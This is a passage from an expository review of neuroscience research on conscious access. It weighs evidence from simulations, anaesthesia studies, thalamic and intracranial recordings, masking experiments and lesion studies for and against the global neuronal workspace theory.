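Several systems in the brainstem, hypothalamus and basal forebrain control waking by releasing acetylcholine, noradrenaline, serotonin and histamine across the cortex and thalamus. In their 2005 simulation, Dehaene and Changeux reduced all of these to one steady current that brings every neuron closer to firing. The network resembled their four-level model of the attentional blink. They raised the current in steps and measured how long a stimulus had to last to cause ignition:

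| Vigilance current (µA/cm²) | Stimulus needed for ignition | Spontaneous activity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.6 | None works, however long or strong | None |
| 0.6 | More than 30 ms | None |
| 0.8 | 15 ms | Fast rhythms begin |
| 1.0 | 5 ms | Fast rhythms, with rare ignitions |
| Above 1.2 | Blocked while another ignition lasts | A steady stream of ignitions |

At the lowest settings, a stimulus activated only the first thalamic and cortical stages. Dehaene and Changeux compare this with findings from sleep and the vegetative state, in which sounds activate the thalamus and auditory cortex but not the prefrontal, parietal and cingulate areas they usually activate. At a setting of 0.6, the network was silent but a long stimulus could still ignite it. They tentatively compare this to the minimally conscious state, in which patients show fluctuating signs of awareness.

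The rhythms appeared through a Hopf bifurcation, in which a system at rest starts to oscillate. Their frequency was about 30 to 35 cycles per second from the start, but their amplitude grew from zero as the square root of the distance above the threshold, so their power grew in proportion to that distance. A rival model by Steyn-Ross and colleagues predicts a sudden jump in EEG power, so recordings of people waking from anaesthesia could distinguish the two. In Dehaene and Changeux's network, vigilance rises gradually above its threshold, whereas ignition is all-or-none.

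At high vigilance the network also ignited without a stimulus. These spontaneous ignitions lasted 200 to 300 milliseconds and almost always began at the top level and spread down, whereas a stimulus activates the levels from the bottom up. Because the simulation was deterministic, Dehaene and Changeux could re-run one of these episodes exactly and add a stimulus for the competing representation at different moments. The stimulus caused only a brief upward wave if it arrived during the ignition, but if it arrived just before, it ignited the network and prevented the spontaneous ignition.

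This may explain inattentional blindness, since a train of thought could keep the workspace busy while an object is in plain view. The model predicts strong prefrontal, parietal and cingulate activity before a stimulus that a distracted person misses. It also predicts that sleep deprivation raises the threshold for seeing a brief image, and that nicotine, which mimics acetylcholine, might lower it.

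The single current is a drastic simplification. It leaves out the slow rhythms of sleep and can't distinguish a drug that quietens the brainstem from one that blocks receptors in the cortex. The simulation shows that a general change in excitability is enough to turn ignition on and off, but researchers have to record from brains to find out what anaesthetics change.

### Losing the feedback from front to back

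Ku, Lee and colleagues (2011), in *Preferential Inhibition of Frontal-to-Parietal Feedback Connectivity*, recorded EEG from 18 surgical patients before, during and after anaesthesia with propofol or sevoflurane. One of their measures, symbolic transfer entropy, replaces each short run of voltages with its rank order, so that 4, 9 and 6 microvolts become 1, 3 and 2. It then measures how well one site's past predicts another's future, much as Deco and colleagues did with fMRI. The drugs mainly reduced the influence of frontal sites on parietal ones.

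Propofol and sevoflurane both strengthen inhibition through GABA receptors, so the effect might have been specific to drugs of that kind. Ketamine mainly blocks NMDA receptors and produces a very different EEG. The American Society of Anesthesiologists' *Common brain processes of anesthetic-induced unconsciousness identified* (2013) describes how UnCheol Lee, George Mashour and colleagues therefore repeated the measurement in 30 surgical patients who received ketamine and compared the results with those of the earlier 18. The review *Ketamine Across the Dose–State Continuum* reports that ketamine also reduced the feedback influence but spared the feedforward influence. Feedback had been the stronger of the two in waking patients, but it no longer was under ketamine.

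The GNW predicts something like this, because ignition depends on feedback, which in the Paris group's models acts mainly through NMDA receptors. But transfer entropy measures only how well activity in one area helps predict later activity in another. If the thalamus drives the frontal cortex slightly before the parietal cortex, frontal activity will predict parietal activity even if no signal passes between them. A change in the thalamus could therefore look like a loss of feedback.

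Single-neuron recordings avoid some of the blurring of scalp EEG. In an experiment described in Neuroscience News' *A 'Communication Breakdown' During General Anesthesia*, Karen Schroeder, Mashour and colleagues gave ketamine to monkeys. Neurons in the primary sensory cortex still represented the stimulus, but transfer entropy between neurons in different cortical areas fell significantly.

Ketamine's effects make it hard to treat lost feedback as a sign of lost consciousness. People under ketamine do not respond to their surroundings, but *General Anesthesia* describes intense dreams, hallucinations and a distorted sense of self. The brain's response to a magnetic pulse is nearly as complex under ketamine as in waking, unlike its response under propofol or xenon. Anaesthetists call this state disconnected consciousness, meaning experience without awareness of the surroundings. The loss of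 feedback that all three drugs cause may therefore mark disconnection from the world rather than the absence of experience.

A workspace theorist could reply that ketamine might leave enough of the medial frontal-parietal network working to support a dream. *Bottom-Up and Top-Down Mechanisms of General Anesthetics Modulate Different Dimensions of Consciousness* associates this network with dreams and other internally generated experience, and a lateral frontal-parietal network with awareness of the environment. The EEG measure reflects the lateral network, so it may not show whether the medial one is still working. Experimenters could test this by waking people from ketamine, asking whether they had been dreaming, and comparing the medial network in those who had and had not.

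### Fewer patterns, closer to the wiring

Functional connectivity, the correlation of activity between brain areas, keeps changing in a waking brain even when a person is doing nothing. Activity in two areas with no strong direct link may rise and fall together for some seconds and then stop doing so. Uhrig et al. (2018) hypothesized that under anaesthesia the pattern of correlations comes to resemble the pattern of anatomical connections. They used fMRI to scan macaques that were awake or under propofol, ketamine or sevoflurane, with three animals in each condition, and used a computer program to sort the changing correlations into a few recurring patterns.

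Barttfeld and colleagues had already found this effect in monkeys under propofol in 2015. The anaesthetized brain spent more of its time in patterns of correlated activity that followed its anatomical connections, while the waking brain moved through a more varied set. In a related finding from 2019, Demertzi and colleagues reported that unresponsive patients with severe brain injuries spent less time than healthy people in a complex pattern of long-distance correlations, and more time in one where distant areas were only weakly correlated.

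Both results fit the GNW, since a workspace that links different processors from moment to moment should produce varied patterns. They don't favour the GNW over integrated information theory, which also predicts that an unconscious brain has a poorer set of states. They also don't concern any particular content, because nobody was looking for a stimulus during the scans.

### Patients who cannot respond

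After a severe brain injury, some people open their eyes but show no behavioural sign of awareness, a condition called unresponsive wakefulness syndrome. Doctors who rely on behaviour alone often misdiagnose it, and some of these patients produce voluntary brain activity when asked. Ihalainen, Annen and colleagues (2024), in *Lateral frontoparietal effective connectivity differentiates and predicts state of consciousness*, tried to identify such people from 20 to 30 minutes of resting EEG. They studied 11 unresponsive patients, 12 minimally conscious patients who could follow commands or communicate to some degree, and 11 healthy people. They fitted a model of interacting groups of neurons to each person's EEG to estimate the strength of connections between four parts of the default mode network.

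Brain scans showed that six of the unresponsive patients had no preserved metabolism in the frontal and parietal association cortex, while the other five had some. Connectivity between the medial prefrontal and left parietal cortex separated those six from both the minimally conscious patients and the healthy people. The models trained by Ihalainen and colleagues classed the other five as conscious with a probability above 0.92.

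The comparison with minimally conscious patients makes it less likely that the models only detected brain damage, since those patients were injured too. But 11 of the 12 also had preserved frontal and parietal metabolism. The models may have learned to recognize working frontal and parietal cortex, in which case they would have classed the five patients as conscious whether or not they were. Stronger evidence would come from a patient who was classed as conscious from EEG and later recovered and remembered the period, or who answered questions through brain activity.

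### A switch inside single neurons

Feedback might fail under anaesthesia because higher areas stop sending it, or because the receiving neurons stop responding to it. Mototaka Suzuki and Matthew Larkum found evidence in mice for a change in the receiving neurons, and this finding became the basis of dendritic integration theory. *Do psychic cells generate consciousness?* (Suzuki and Aru, 2025) gives a recent account of the theory.

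The theory concerns the large pyramidal cells of layer 5. Feedforward signals arrive near their cell bodies, deep in the cortex, while feedback reaches their upper, or apical, dendrites in layer 1. An input so far from the cell body would normally fade on the way down. In a waking animal, the cell boosts it:

1. Feedback at the fine upper branches opens NMDA receptors and produces a local electrical spike.
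2. Several of these spikes, from different branches, combine near the main fork of the dendrite and open calcium channels.
3. The resulting calcium spike makes the cell body fire a burst.

Suzuki and Larkum imitated feedback by shining light on the upper dendrites of neurons in genetically modified mice. In waking mice, the cell bodies fired rapidly. Under isoflurane, urethane or a mixture of ketamine and xylazine, the same light produced little or no firing. Feedforward input can still make these cells fire under anaesthesia, so the drugs disconnected the upper dendrites from the cell body but left the rest of the cell working.

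Blocking metabotropic glutamate receptors and muscarinic acetylcholine receptors in waking mice also uncoupled the dendrites from the cell bodies. These receptors change the chemistry inside a cell, whereas AMPA and NMDA receptors pass current directly. Inactivating a higher-order part of the thalamus uncoupled the dendrites too. This would explain how an arousal signal can switch feedback on and off without changing the wiring. Natural sleep may work in a similar way, since the dendrites and cell bodies of layer 5 cells also become uncoupled during sleep spindles, a type of brain wave in dreamless sleep.

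Bharioke, Munz and colleagues (2022), in *General anesthesia globally synchronizes activity selectively in layer 5 cortical pyramidal neurons*, found that different anaesthetics made layer 5 pyramidal neurons fire in synchrony across the mouse cortex. No other cortical cell type did so consistently. The synchrony appeared with the loss of consciousness and disappeared with its recovery. Such uniform firing, like that in a seizure, carries little information about any particular content.

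Suzuki and Aru propose that this coupling could control ignition, which would make their theory a cellular mechanism for the GNW. They also describe the theory as compatible with Lamme's theory and with integrated information theory, so evidence for the switch supports none of the three over the others. The theory fits the GNW only loosely, because the GNW gives the main role to cells in layers II and III. Aru, Suzuki and colleagues (2019) make a more distinctive prediction in *Coupling the State and Contents of Consciousness*, that cortical processing is unconscious if it does not involve layer 5 cells.

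Takahashi and colleagues (2016) trained mice to report a faint touch on a whisker. Calcium signals in the upper dendrites of layer 5 cells predicted which touches the mice would detect. Activating these dendrites with light increased detection, but also made the mice respond when nothing had touched them. The mice may have felt a touch that was not there, or they may have become more ready to respond. Van Vugt and colleagues found the same ambiguity in monkeys.

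If ketamine uncouples the dendrites in people as it does in mice, and people under ketamine still dream, then coupling throughout the cortex can't be necessary for all experience. But the mice also received xylazine, a sedative, so their state may not have matched that of a dreaming patient. Recordings showing that a person's dendrites were uncoupled during a dream would settle the matter, but nobody can make them yet.

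### Recording from the human thalamus

The thalamus is made up of many clusters of neurons called nuclei. Some mainly relay signals from the senses, while the intralaminar and mediodorsal nuclei communicate widely with the cortex. *Thalamus and consciousness*, a review of 167 articles, collected 346 findings about particular nuclei, of which 284 supported a link with consciousness. Most of these concerned the intralaminar group. These counts partly reflect which nuclei researchers chose to study, and they combine findings about being awake with findings about seeing something.

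Fang, Dang and colleagues (2025), in *Human high-order thalamic nuclei gate conscious perception through the thalamofrontal loop*, studied conscious vision in five men who had electrodes in the thalamus and prefrontal cortex as part of their treatment for severe headaches that drugs did not relieve. A patterned image appeared briefly to one side of a fixation point, at a contrast that made it visible on only some trials. The patients reported whether they had seen it with an eye movement that they could not prepare during the delay after the image. These movements were similar on seen and unseen trials. This removes much of the confusion between seeing and planning a movement that affected van Vugt and colleagues' experiment.

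Dolan (2025) reports in *Neuroscientists identify key gatekeeper of human consciousness* that seen and unseen trials began to differ at about 200 milliseconds. The difference appeared earlier and more strongly in the intralaminar and medial nuclei than in the ventral nuclei or the prefrontal cortex. According to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *Key Brain Gateway to Conscious Perception Identified*, slow rhythms of 2 to 8 cycles per second in these nuclei drove synchrony with the prefrontal cortex, particularly its lateral part. Computer programs were more accurate at identifying from the activity whether the patient had seen the image than at identifying its contrast, the direction of the eye movement or the reaction time.

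The thalamic signal is therefore more closely related to whether the patient saw something than to what the image looked like. In Scientific American's *Scientists Identify a Brain Structure That Filters Consciousness*, Liad Mudrik, a neuroscientist at Tel Aviv University, raises the separate concern that the task may have captured attention to the image instead of conscious experience of it. An image that drew more attention would be seen more often, so matching the eye movements does not rule this out.

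Kronemer, Aksen and colleagues (2022), in *Human visual consciousness involves large scale cortical and subcortical networks*, had earlier recorded from seven people with epilepsy who had electrodes in or beside the intralaminar thalamus. A faint face appeared for 50 milliseconds, and the patients reported seeing it on about half of the trials. When they did, the electrodes picked up a two-phase wave, which the researchers named the thalamic awareness potential. It began at about 250 milliseconds and first peaked at about 430, after the visual awareness negativity (VAN), an early negative wave in the scalp EEG, and before the P3b.

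The recording time was too short to test whether the thalamic wave also appeared when patients did not have to report the face. The team approached this question with fMRI in 65 healthy people, who reported faces in some positions on the screen and ignored identical faces in others. After people see a face, their pupils widen, they blink more and they make fewer of the tiny eye movements called microsaccades. The team trained a program on these signs in the reported trials, then used it to estimate which of the other faces each person had seen.

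Blood-oxygen signals in the thalamus, midbrain, anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex rose more for seen than for unseen faces about three seconds after the face appeared, whether or not people had to report it. The thalamic response did not differ between the report and no-report conditions. Scalp recordings in the same kind of task showed that having to report did not affect the visual awareness negativity (VAN) but made the later waves larger.

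Pupils also widen with arousal, so sorting trials by eye measurements could select moments of high arousal instead of moments of seeing. Kronemer and colleagues checked for this by applying the program to the gaps between faces. The thalamus and salience network also became more active after moments in the gaps that the program labelled "seen", so part of the effect accompanies arousal without any new image. A response in these regions remained after the researchers removed the activity linked to pupils, blinks and microsaccades.

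### Starting, permitting or amplifying access

If the thalamus starts conscious access, its activity would have to differ between seen and unseen trials before activity in the cortex does. Fang and colleagues found that the difference appeared in the thalamus before the prefrontal cortex, but they did not record from the visual cortex. The earliest thalamic difference, at about 200 milliseconds, coincides with the VAN, and Kronemer and colleagues found that the thalamic wave peaked later than the VAN. Together, the two experiments best fit a sequence in which the visual cortex detects the image, the thalamus responds, and then the prefrontal cortex responds.

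There is better evidence that the thalamus helps permit access. Under anaesthesia and after some brain injuries, electrical stimulation of the central thalamus can partly restore consciousness in monkeys and people. Thalamic activity just before an image appears is also related to whether people detect it. *Rhythmic interactions between the mediodorsal thalamus and prefrontal cortex* combined MEG with recordings from electrodes in the thalamus of six patients during a visual detection task. The phase of slow rhythms in both regions predicted how well people would do, and the prefrontal contribution depended statistically on the thalamic rhythm. In Fang's patients, too, thalamic activity was more synchronized before images that they went on to see. Like the anterior insula's activity before a face, these signals are consistent with a precondition for access.

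Kronemer and colleagues favour amplification, in which visual areas detect a face and a pulse of arousal from the thalamus and midbrain then strengthens the signal. The late start of the thalamic wave and the response without report both fit this account. The three roles can also overlap. In the 2005 simulation, the vigilance current both lowered the ignition threshold and strengthened the response to each stimulus. A brief rise in the current just after an image arrived would do both for that image alone.

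Only an intervention can show that the thalamus affects what people see. *Role of thalamus in human conscious perception* (2025) describes such an intervention in healthy people, using low-intensity focused ultrasound, which can alter activity deep in the brain without surgery. The experimenters aimed it at four regions of the thalamus, the upper and lower parts of the front and back, while participants looked for images near the threshold of visibility. One ultrasound setting had an enhancing effect at the lower front part. The four regions are too large to identify the nuclei responsible.

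Each of the five patients completed many trials, so the data can show a difference between seen and unseen trials within these patients, but five people are too few to show how much the timing varies between people. The recordings may also have missed some nuclei, and chronic pain or epilepsy may alter the rhythms of the thalamus. The signal appeared in both Fang's headache patients and Kronemer's epilepsy patients, which makes it less likely that either illness produced it. But both groups had to report what they saw, so it is still unclear whether the thalamic wave depends on reporting.

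## Brain imaging of seen and unseen stimuli

In the thalamus, activity on seen and unseen trials begins to differ about 200 milliseconds after an image appears. The GNW's most specific claims concern what the cortex does from about that time on. They lead to four predictions for brain imaging, most of them familiar from the 2003 simulation:

- Early activity in the visual areas depends on the strength of the stimulus, whether or not the person sees it.
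- Later activity is all-or-none.
- The late rise includes frontal and parietal areas and a second wave in the visual areas.
- Distant areas synchronize during the late rise.

Lamme's theory also starts with an unconscious wave of activity, so the first prediction does not distinguish between the two theories. But Lamme holds that loops within the visual cortex are enough for seeing, so the difference between seen and unseen stimuli should appear earlier and further back in the brain.

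### Reading words without seeing them

In 2001, Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues used fMRI to find out how far the signal from an invisible word spreads through the brain. Volunteers were shown words for about 30 milliseconds each. Meaningless patterns just before and after a word made it invisible, but volunteers could read it when blank screens replaced the patterns. For each small block of brain tissue, a program fitted the slow rise in blood oxygen that follows neural activity. The activation due to a word is the size of that rise with a word minus its size without one.

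Invisible words activated part of the left fusiform gyrus, on the underside of the brain. This part includes the visual word form area, which Dehaene describes in *Masking, subliminal reading, and the mechanisms of conscious access* as a part of the visual system that systematically responds to written words. The activation was much weaker than for visible words, and the team detected none in the prefrontal and parietal areas that visible words activated. An invisible word also reduced the fusiform response to the same word shown visibly just afterwards, even if one was in capitals and the other in lower case. The visual system had therefore processed the letters as letters, not just as shapes, although the volunteers did not see them.

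The difference in frontal and parietal activity fits the GNW, but *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* points out that masking experiments of this kind change the timing of the mask as well as what people see. The change in timing could cause some of the difference. fMRI is also too slow to distinguish a response that is weak throughout from one that starts at full strength and then dies out, the pattern the GNW predicts for stimuli just below the threshold.

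### A late wave that follows visibility

Del Cul and colleagues used EEG to follow the response as it happened. They recorded from 128 electrodes on each of 12 people while a digit appeared for 16 milliseconds, followed by a mask of four letters around its position. The mask appeared 16, 33, 50, 66, 83 or 100 milliseconds after the digit first appeared. After each trial, subjects said whether the digit was larger or smaller than five, then rated its visibility on a 21-position scale.

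The ratings formed two clusters, one at "not seen" and one at maximal visibility, with few around 25% of the scale. The team counted ratings above 25% as "seen". By this rule, subjects saw a digit on 0.3% of trials without one and 97.4% of trials with the longest delay. The average threshold was 44 milliseconds for the ratings and 41 milliseconds for the judgements about the digit.

A single trial is too noisy to show the brain's response, so EEG researchers average many trials. Random noise shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, so 64 trials reduce it eightfold. The mask also evokes a response, which overlaps with the response to the digit. The team therefore lined up the recordings at the moment the mask appeared, subtracted the response to a mask alone, and lined up the remainder at the moment the digit appeared. This left five waves:

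| Wave | Approximate start | Effect of a longer delay before the mask |
|---|---|---|
| P1a | 85 ms | No significant change |
| P1b | 115 ms | Grows quickly, then levels off |
| N1 | 150 ms | No significant change |
| N2 | 180 ms | Grows quickly, then levels off |
| P3 | 270–300 ms | Grows along an S-shaped curve, like the visibility reports |

To test for an S shape, the team compared the growth between delays of 33 and 66 milliseconds with the combined growth from 16 to 33 and from 66 to 83. A wave that grew linearly with delay would show about equal growth in both, since each covers about 33 milliseconds. Only the P3 grew significantly more in the middle interval.

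In a second test, the team kept the delay at 50 milliseconds and compared trials on which subjects did and did not report seeing the digit. Nine subjects had enough trials of both kinds. Brain responses were alike until about 270 milliseconds, when the P3 became larger on seen trials. In the attentional-blink study by Sergent and colleagues, responses to seen and unseen words also diverged at about this time.

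Subtracting the mask's response assumes that the mask evokes the same response with or without a digit, but the mask's N1 and N2 shrank as the delay grew. The subtraction therefore left artificial positive peaks. These peaks cannot explain the S-shaped growth, because it also appeared in recordings without any subtraction.

A more serious problem is that, as with S-shaped detection curves, the shape alone is weak evidence for a switch. An average P3 of 1 microvolt could mean that half the trials produced 2 microvolts and the other half nothing, or that every trial produced 1. Only the first case is all-or-none. *Bifurcation in brain dynamics reveals a signature of conscious processing* looks for two-state activity on single trials, including trials without a report. It concludes from modelling that averaged activity can rise non-linearly without any split into two states.

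The evidence against an earlier difference is also limited. Nine people is a small sample for showing that a difference is absent, and Del Cul and colleagues accept that single-cell recordings or measures of synchrony might find one. They also describe their statistics for the P3 as weak, though two separate tests identified the same wave.

### Does the late rise reach the front of the brain?

Del Cul and colleagues estimated where the waves came from by modelling the cortex as 10,000 small current sources and calculating which combination would best explain the voltages on the scalp. Before about 300 milliseconds, activity moved from the back of the brain into the temporal and parietal lobes. Then it rose suddenly in the lower part of the prefrontal cortex, and the areas further back became active again. The GNW predicts this pattern, but many combinations of sources can produce the same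 voltages on the scalp.

Electrodes inside the skull avoid much of this uncertainty. In *Converging Intracranial Markers of Conscious Access*, Gaillard, Dehaene and colleagues (2009) recorded from electrodes in the brains of ten people with epilepsy. Each word appeared for 29 milliseconds after a mask, and on some trials a second mask followed and made the word invisible. Patients judged whether each word was threatening, like "danger", or neutral, like "cousin". Their sensitivity (d′) was 2.24 for visible words and 0.02, which is chance, for invisible ones.

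The team subtracted the signals of neighbouring contacts on the same electrode, so that each recording reflected nearby tissue. They then compared the voltage with and without a word. Of the 176 recording sites, 43 responded to masked words and 121 to visible ones:

| Lobe | Sites | Responded to masked words | Responded to visible words | Responses diverged at |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occipital | 55 | 40% | 76% | 215 ms |
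| Temporal | 78 | 14% | 63% | 275 ms |
| Parietal | 24 | 17% | 50% | No significant divergence |
| Frontal | 19 | 32% | 95% | 347 ms |

The results fit the first two predictions well. At 130 milliseconds, the responses to masked and visible words looked similar. Responses to masked words lasted 60 milliseconds on average, compared with 378 for visible words. However, a quarter of the responses to masked words still occurred at about 600 to 700 milliseconds, when, according to the theory, they should have died out. Gaillard and colleagues suggest that activity may have kept circulating in local loops, or that the patients' effort to see the words prolonged it.

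All 19 frontal sites came from two patients, and none were in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex, the region most emphasized in the GNW. The test of whether masking affected frontal sites more than occipital ones was only borderline significant (p = 0.05).

Gaillard and colleagues found that 69% of recording sites responded to visible words, even though doctors had chosen the sites for medical reasons, and they interpret this as broadcasting. But a broadcast has to deliver a particular content, and a change in voltage shows only that a word had some effect at a site. Arousal or preparing an answer could also cause widespread responses that carry no information about which word appeared.

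### What "long-distance" and "causal" mean

Gaillard and colleagues measured synchrony between pairs of sites in the same patient. On each trial, they found how far one site's rhythm was ahead of the other's at a given frequency. This gap can be drawn as an arrow of length 1 on a clock face, and phase synchrony is the length of the average arrow over all trials. Four arrows at 3 o'clock give 1, while arrows at 12, 3, 6 and 9 o'clock cancel out and give 0. The measure does not depend on how strong the rhythms are, so synchrony can rise while the rhythms weaken.

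Between 300 and 500 milliseconds after a visible word appeared, synchrony rose in the beta band (13 to 30 cycles per second) while beta power fell. Masked words caused no such rise across the 1,283 pairs, only a small, brief one within the visual cortex at 200 to 300 milliseconds.

Many of these pairs lay close together, so the rise over all pairs is only weak evidence about distant sites. As a stricter test, the team looked at 72 pairs with one site in each hemisphere and found a rise for visible words and a fall for masked ones. They could not test the GNW's most important prediction, that frontal and posterior areas synchronize, because few patients had electrodes in both.

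The Paris group's simulations had produced synchrony mainly in the faster gamma band, at around 40 cycles per second. Gaillard and colleagues attribute the difference to the time signals take to travel long distances across the cortex, which they estimate at 5 to 15 milliseconds. A delay of 10 milliseconds is a fifth of a cycle at 20 cycles per second, but four fifths of a cycle at 80. Distant areas should therefore synchronize more easily at the slower rhythm. This explanation is plausible, but it was proposed after the result, and the theory had not specified a frequency beforehand.

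The team's other measure, Granger causality, is based on the same idea as the measure Deco and colleagues applied to fMRI scans. A program predicts the signal at site A from A's previous 20 milliseconds, then predicts it again with site B's previous 20 milliseconds added. If adding B reduces the prediction error from 110 units to 100, B's influence on A is 10%. The team subtracted the value for trials without a word and called the result the causal gain.

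Between 300 and 500 milliseconds, the causal gain rose strongly for visible words but not significantly for masked words. Influence increased in both directions, slightly more from back to front, but this difference would not be significant after correction for the three time windows tested. For masked words, influence between 200 and 300 milliseconds was unexpectedly greater from front to back than from back to front. Gaillard and colleagues suggest that this was because the patients were directing attention to a word they could not make out.

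"Causal" is meant only statistically here, and as with transfer entropy, a third area that drives both sites could produce the same result. Each estimate used 320 milliseconds of recording, so the measure detects brief signals poorly and its timing is imprecise. The significance levels (p < 10⁻¹³ for the rise in causal gain) are probably overstated, because the tests treated 1,806 pairs as independent observations even though they came from ten brains and many shared electrodes.

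The patients could do their task, judging whether a word was threatening, only when the word was visible. The late synchrony and causal gain may therefore come from making that judgment. Gaillard and colleagues acknowledge this, but reply that patients worked at least as hard on the masked words.

### Damage to the prefrontal cortex

If the prefrontal cortex helps to produce conscious access, damage to it should make a masked image harder to see. Del Cul, Dehaene and colleagues (2009), in *Causal role of prefrontal cortex in the threshold for access to consciousness*, tested this in 15 patients with lesions confined to parts of the prefrontal cortex. They measured the delay each patient needed between the image and the mask, using both the patient's judgements about the image and reports of seeing it. Because frontal damage can impair attention, they also cued where or when the image would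 appear.

The patients had higher thresholds with every kind of cue, and the effect was largest after damage to the left anterior prefrontal cortex. Their reports of seeing were more impaired than their judgements. On trials with the same reported visibility, the patients' judgements were about as accurate as normal.

This last result is evidence against the idea that the patients saw normally and had only become more cautious about saying so. More cautious patients would have reported some clear sightings as "unseen" and been unusually accurate on those trials. A loss of sensitivity could have hidden this effect by lowering accuracy, but in that case the patients really did see less. Del Cul and colleagues propose that judgements and reports of seeing draw on partly separate routes, and that reports depend more on the prefrontal cortex.

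The obvious objection is that people with extensive frontal damage are not blind. *Conscious perception in patients with prefrontal damage* notes that such patients show no clinical signs of a deficit in consciousness. *The Neural Correlates of Consciousness and Attention* describes cases in which surgeons removed prefrontal areas on both sides without impairing consciousness. By contrast, damage to the primary visual cortex eliminates ordinary sight in the matching part of the visual field.

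Workspace theorists can reply that ordinary life is a poor test. The multiple sclerosis patients in the 2009 study by Reuter and colleagues needed only 12 to 14 milliseconds more than healthy people, a difference nobody would notice with objects that stay in view for seconds. In the GNW, the workspace also includes parietal and cingulate cortex, so the remaining areas might take over from the damaged ones.

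Nakamura and Mishkin removed frontal and parietal cortex on one side of monkeys' brains and cut the routes from the visual cortex to the frontal and parietal cortex on the other side. According to *A little history goes a long way*, the monkeys then behaved as if they were chronically blind, although their visual cortex was intact. However, a monkey that sees an object but can't direct its attention or movements towards it might behave the same way. The surgery affected both parietal and frontal cortex, so it can't show what the prefrontal cortex does alone.

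Most interventions on the prefrontal cortex alone have had modest effects. Lesions in monkeys raised the brightness needed to detect a light. Magnetic stimulation in people made stimuli harder to see in one experiment and easier to detect in another. These results are consistent with the prefrontal cortex helping signals reach awareness. They are hard to reconcile with a version of the GNW in which people can't see anything without the prefrontal cortex, unless its undamaged parts are enough for them to see.

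### Seeing, or saying yes?

Fahrenfort, Johnson and colleagues (2025), in *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, argue that sorting trials by what participants report mixes up whether they saw the stimulus with how willing they were to say "yes".

An invented example shows the problem. Suppose a faint image adds 2 units of evidence on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and that the recorded brain signal simply equals the evidence. This brain has no switch and no ignition. The sorted averages still depend on the observer's criterion:

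| Criterion | Reported as seen | Average signal when seen | Average signal when unseen | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 (liberal) | 69% | 2.51 | 0.86 | 1.65 |
| 2.5 (cautious) | 31% | 3.14 | 1.49 | 1.65 |
| 3.5 (very cautious) | 7% | 3.94 | 1.86 | 2.08 |

When an observer becomes more cautious, the weakest seen trials become unseen. These trials are stronger than any that were already unseen, so the average signal rises in both categories. A researcher looking only at unseen trials would conclude that the cautious observer does far more unconscious processing. Although this brain has no ignition, sorting its trials always produces a large difference between seen and unseen.

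Fahrenfort and colleagues tested the effect in two EEG experiments in which people looked for a square in a rapid stream of textures. Sixteen people pressed a button when they saw it, and another 26 used the four-step Perceptual Awareness Scale, which runs from "no experience" to "clear experience". Misses led to an unpleasant tone and a small fine in some blocks, and false alarms did in others. Changing which error was penalized shifted the criterion a lot but sensitivity only slightly. In the first experiment, c went from −0.30 to 0.73 and d′ from 2.12 to 2.39.

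The team then used a computer program to detect from the EEG whether a square had been present. When they sorted trials by report, the program did better in the cautious condition, as the model predicts. Without sorting, this advantage disappeared. The criterion affected the signals at 266 and 430 milliseconds but not at 137, so the distortion fell in the period when, according to the GNW, conscious access occurs. The distortion mainly affected unseen trials in the first experiment and seen trials in the second. A reviewer, whose comments appear with *Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures of consciousness*, worried that unequal numbers of trials could have biased the program. The team had matched the numbers between the two conditions, and got similar results without matching.

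Sandberg and Overgaard (2025), in *Comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity of neural measures’*, reply that punishment would distort almost any psychological test. The instructions also told people to choose the lowest step only if they were "100% convinced" that no square had appeared, which measures confidence more than experience. They add that most comparisons of clearer and less clear experiences only test whether there is any difference, so a change in the size of the difference rarely matters. In *Response to comment on ‘Criterion placement threatens the construct validity’* (2025), Fahrenfort and colleagues answer that criteria also shift without punishment, for example when targets become more common, and that acknowledging a confound does not remove it.

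In the example above, the difference between seen and unseen trials changes little with the criterion, as Sandberg and Overgaard would expect. But any signal that follows the evidence would have this difference, so finding it does not show that the signal is related to awareness.

This weakens the 2007 masking study's comparison of seen and unseen trials more than its test of how the P3 grows with delay. The larger P3 on seen trials at a delay of 50 milliseconds and the small P3 on unseen trials both depend on sorting trials by subjects' reports, and the small P3 could come partly from glimpses that cautious subjects rated as unseen. The S-shaped growth of the P3 doesn't depend on sorting, because the team averaged all the trials at each delay.

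### Confidence

People who see a digit clearly are also surer of their answer, so late frontal activity might reflect confidence. In 2006, Lau and Passingham tried to remove a related confound, accuracy, by finding masking conditions in which people judged a target equally well but reported seeing it more often in some than in others. fMRI showed more activity in the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex when people reported seeing the target more often. However, they may also have felt surer in those conditions, because equal accuracy does not imply equal confidence.

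Awareness and confidence may differ. Sandberg and Overgaard cite an experiment in which false feedback affected ratings of awareness and confidence in similar but not identical ways, and they conclude that the two depend on partly different processes. Fahrenfort and colleagues have found that rewards and the frequency of targets can shift confidence without changing experience. An imaging study could shift confidence in this way and measure the frontal signal. If the signal changes while experience stays the same, it is a poor marker of seeing.

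The lesion study leaves the same question open. Prefrontal damage affected people's reports of seeing a stimulus more than it affected their accuracy, which could mean that the prefrontal cortex contributes to experience itself or to people's assessment of what they experienced.

### Is awareness all-or-none?

The two clusters of ratings in the digit experiment suggest that people either see a digit or don't. But when Sergent and Dehaene used the same kind of scale with masked words, the ratings rose gradually. People may be less likely to partly see a simple digit than a word, because they can recognize parts of a word.

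The Perceptual Awareness Scale was developed because volunteers describing their experiences in their own way distinguished intermediate steps, such as a brief glimpse. Sandberg and Overgaard cite work by Andersen and colleagues (2016), in which occipital MEG activity before 300 milliseconds predicted graded changes in awareness. If awareness comes in degrees and follows early activity at the back of the brain, the late frontal rise could come from deciding what to report. The Paris group answers that access is all-or-none but the amount of detail that gets in varies. This is consistent with graded ratings, but it explains why they follow early visual activity so closely only if that activity determines how much detail is available.

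### Recordings inside the skull since 2009

The review *Neural correlates of perceptual consciousness from within* covers 37 intracranial studies published between 2001 and 2025. Of these, 20 used large electrodes to compare seen and unseen images. In 18 of the 20, patients always had to report what they saw, so the problem that Gaillard and colleagues acknowledged in 2009 affects most of the later evidence.

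The most consistent signals come from the visual cortex beyond its primary area. Fisch and colleagues (2009) recorded from 11 patients as they tried to recognize masked pictures. From about 150 milliseconds, sites specialized for one category, often faces, responded far more strongly when the patient recognized the picture. This is earlier than the divergence Del Cul and colleagues found, and fits Lamme's theory better than the GNW.

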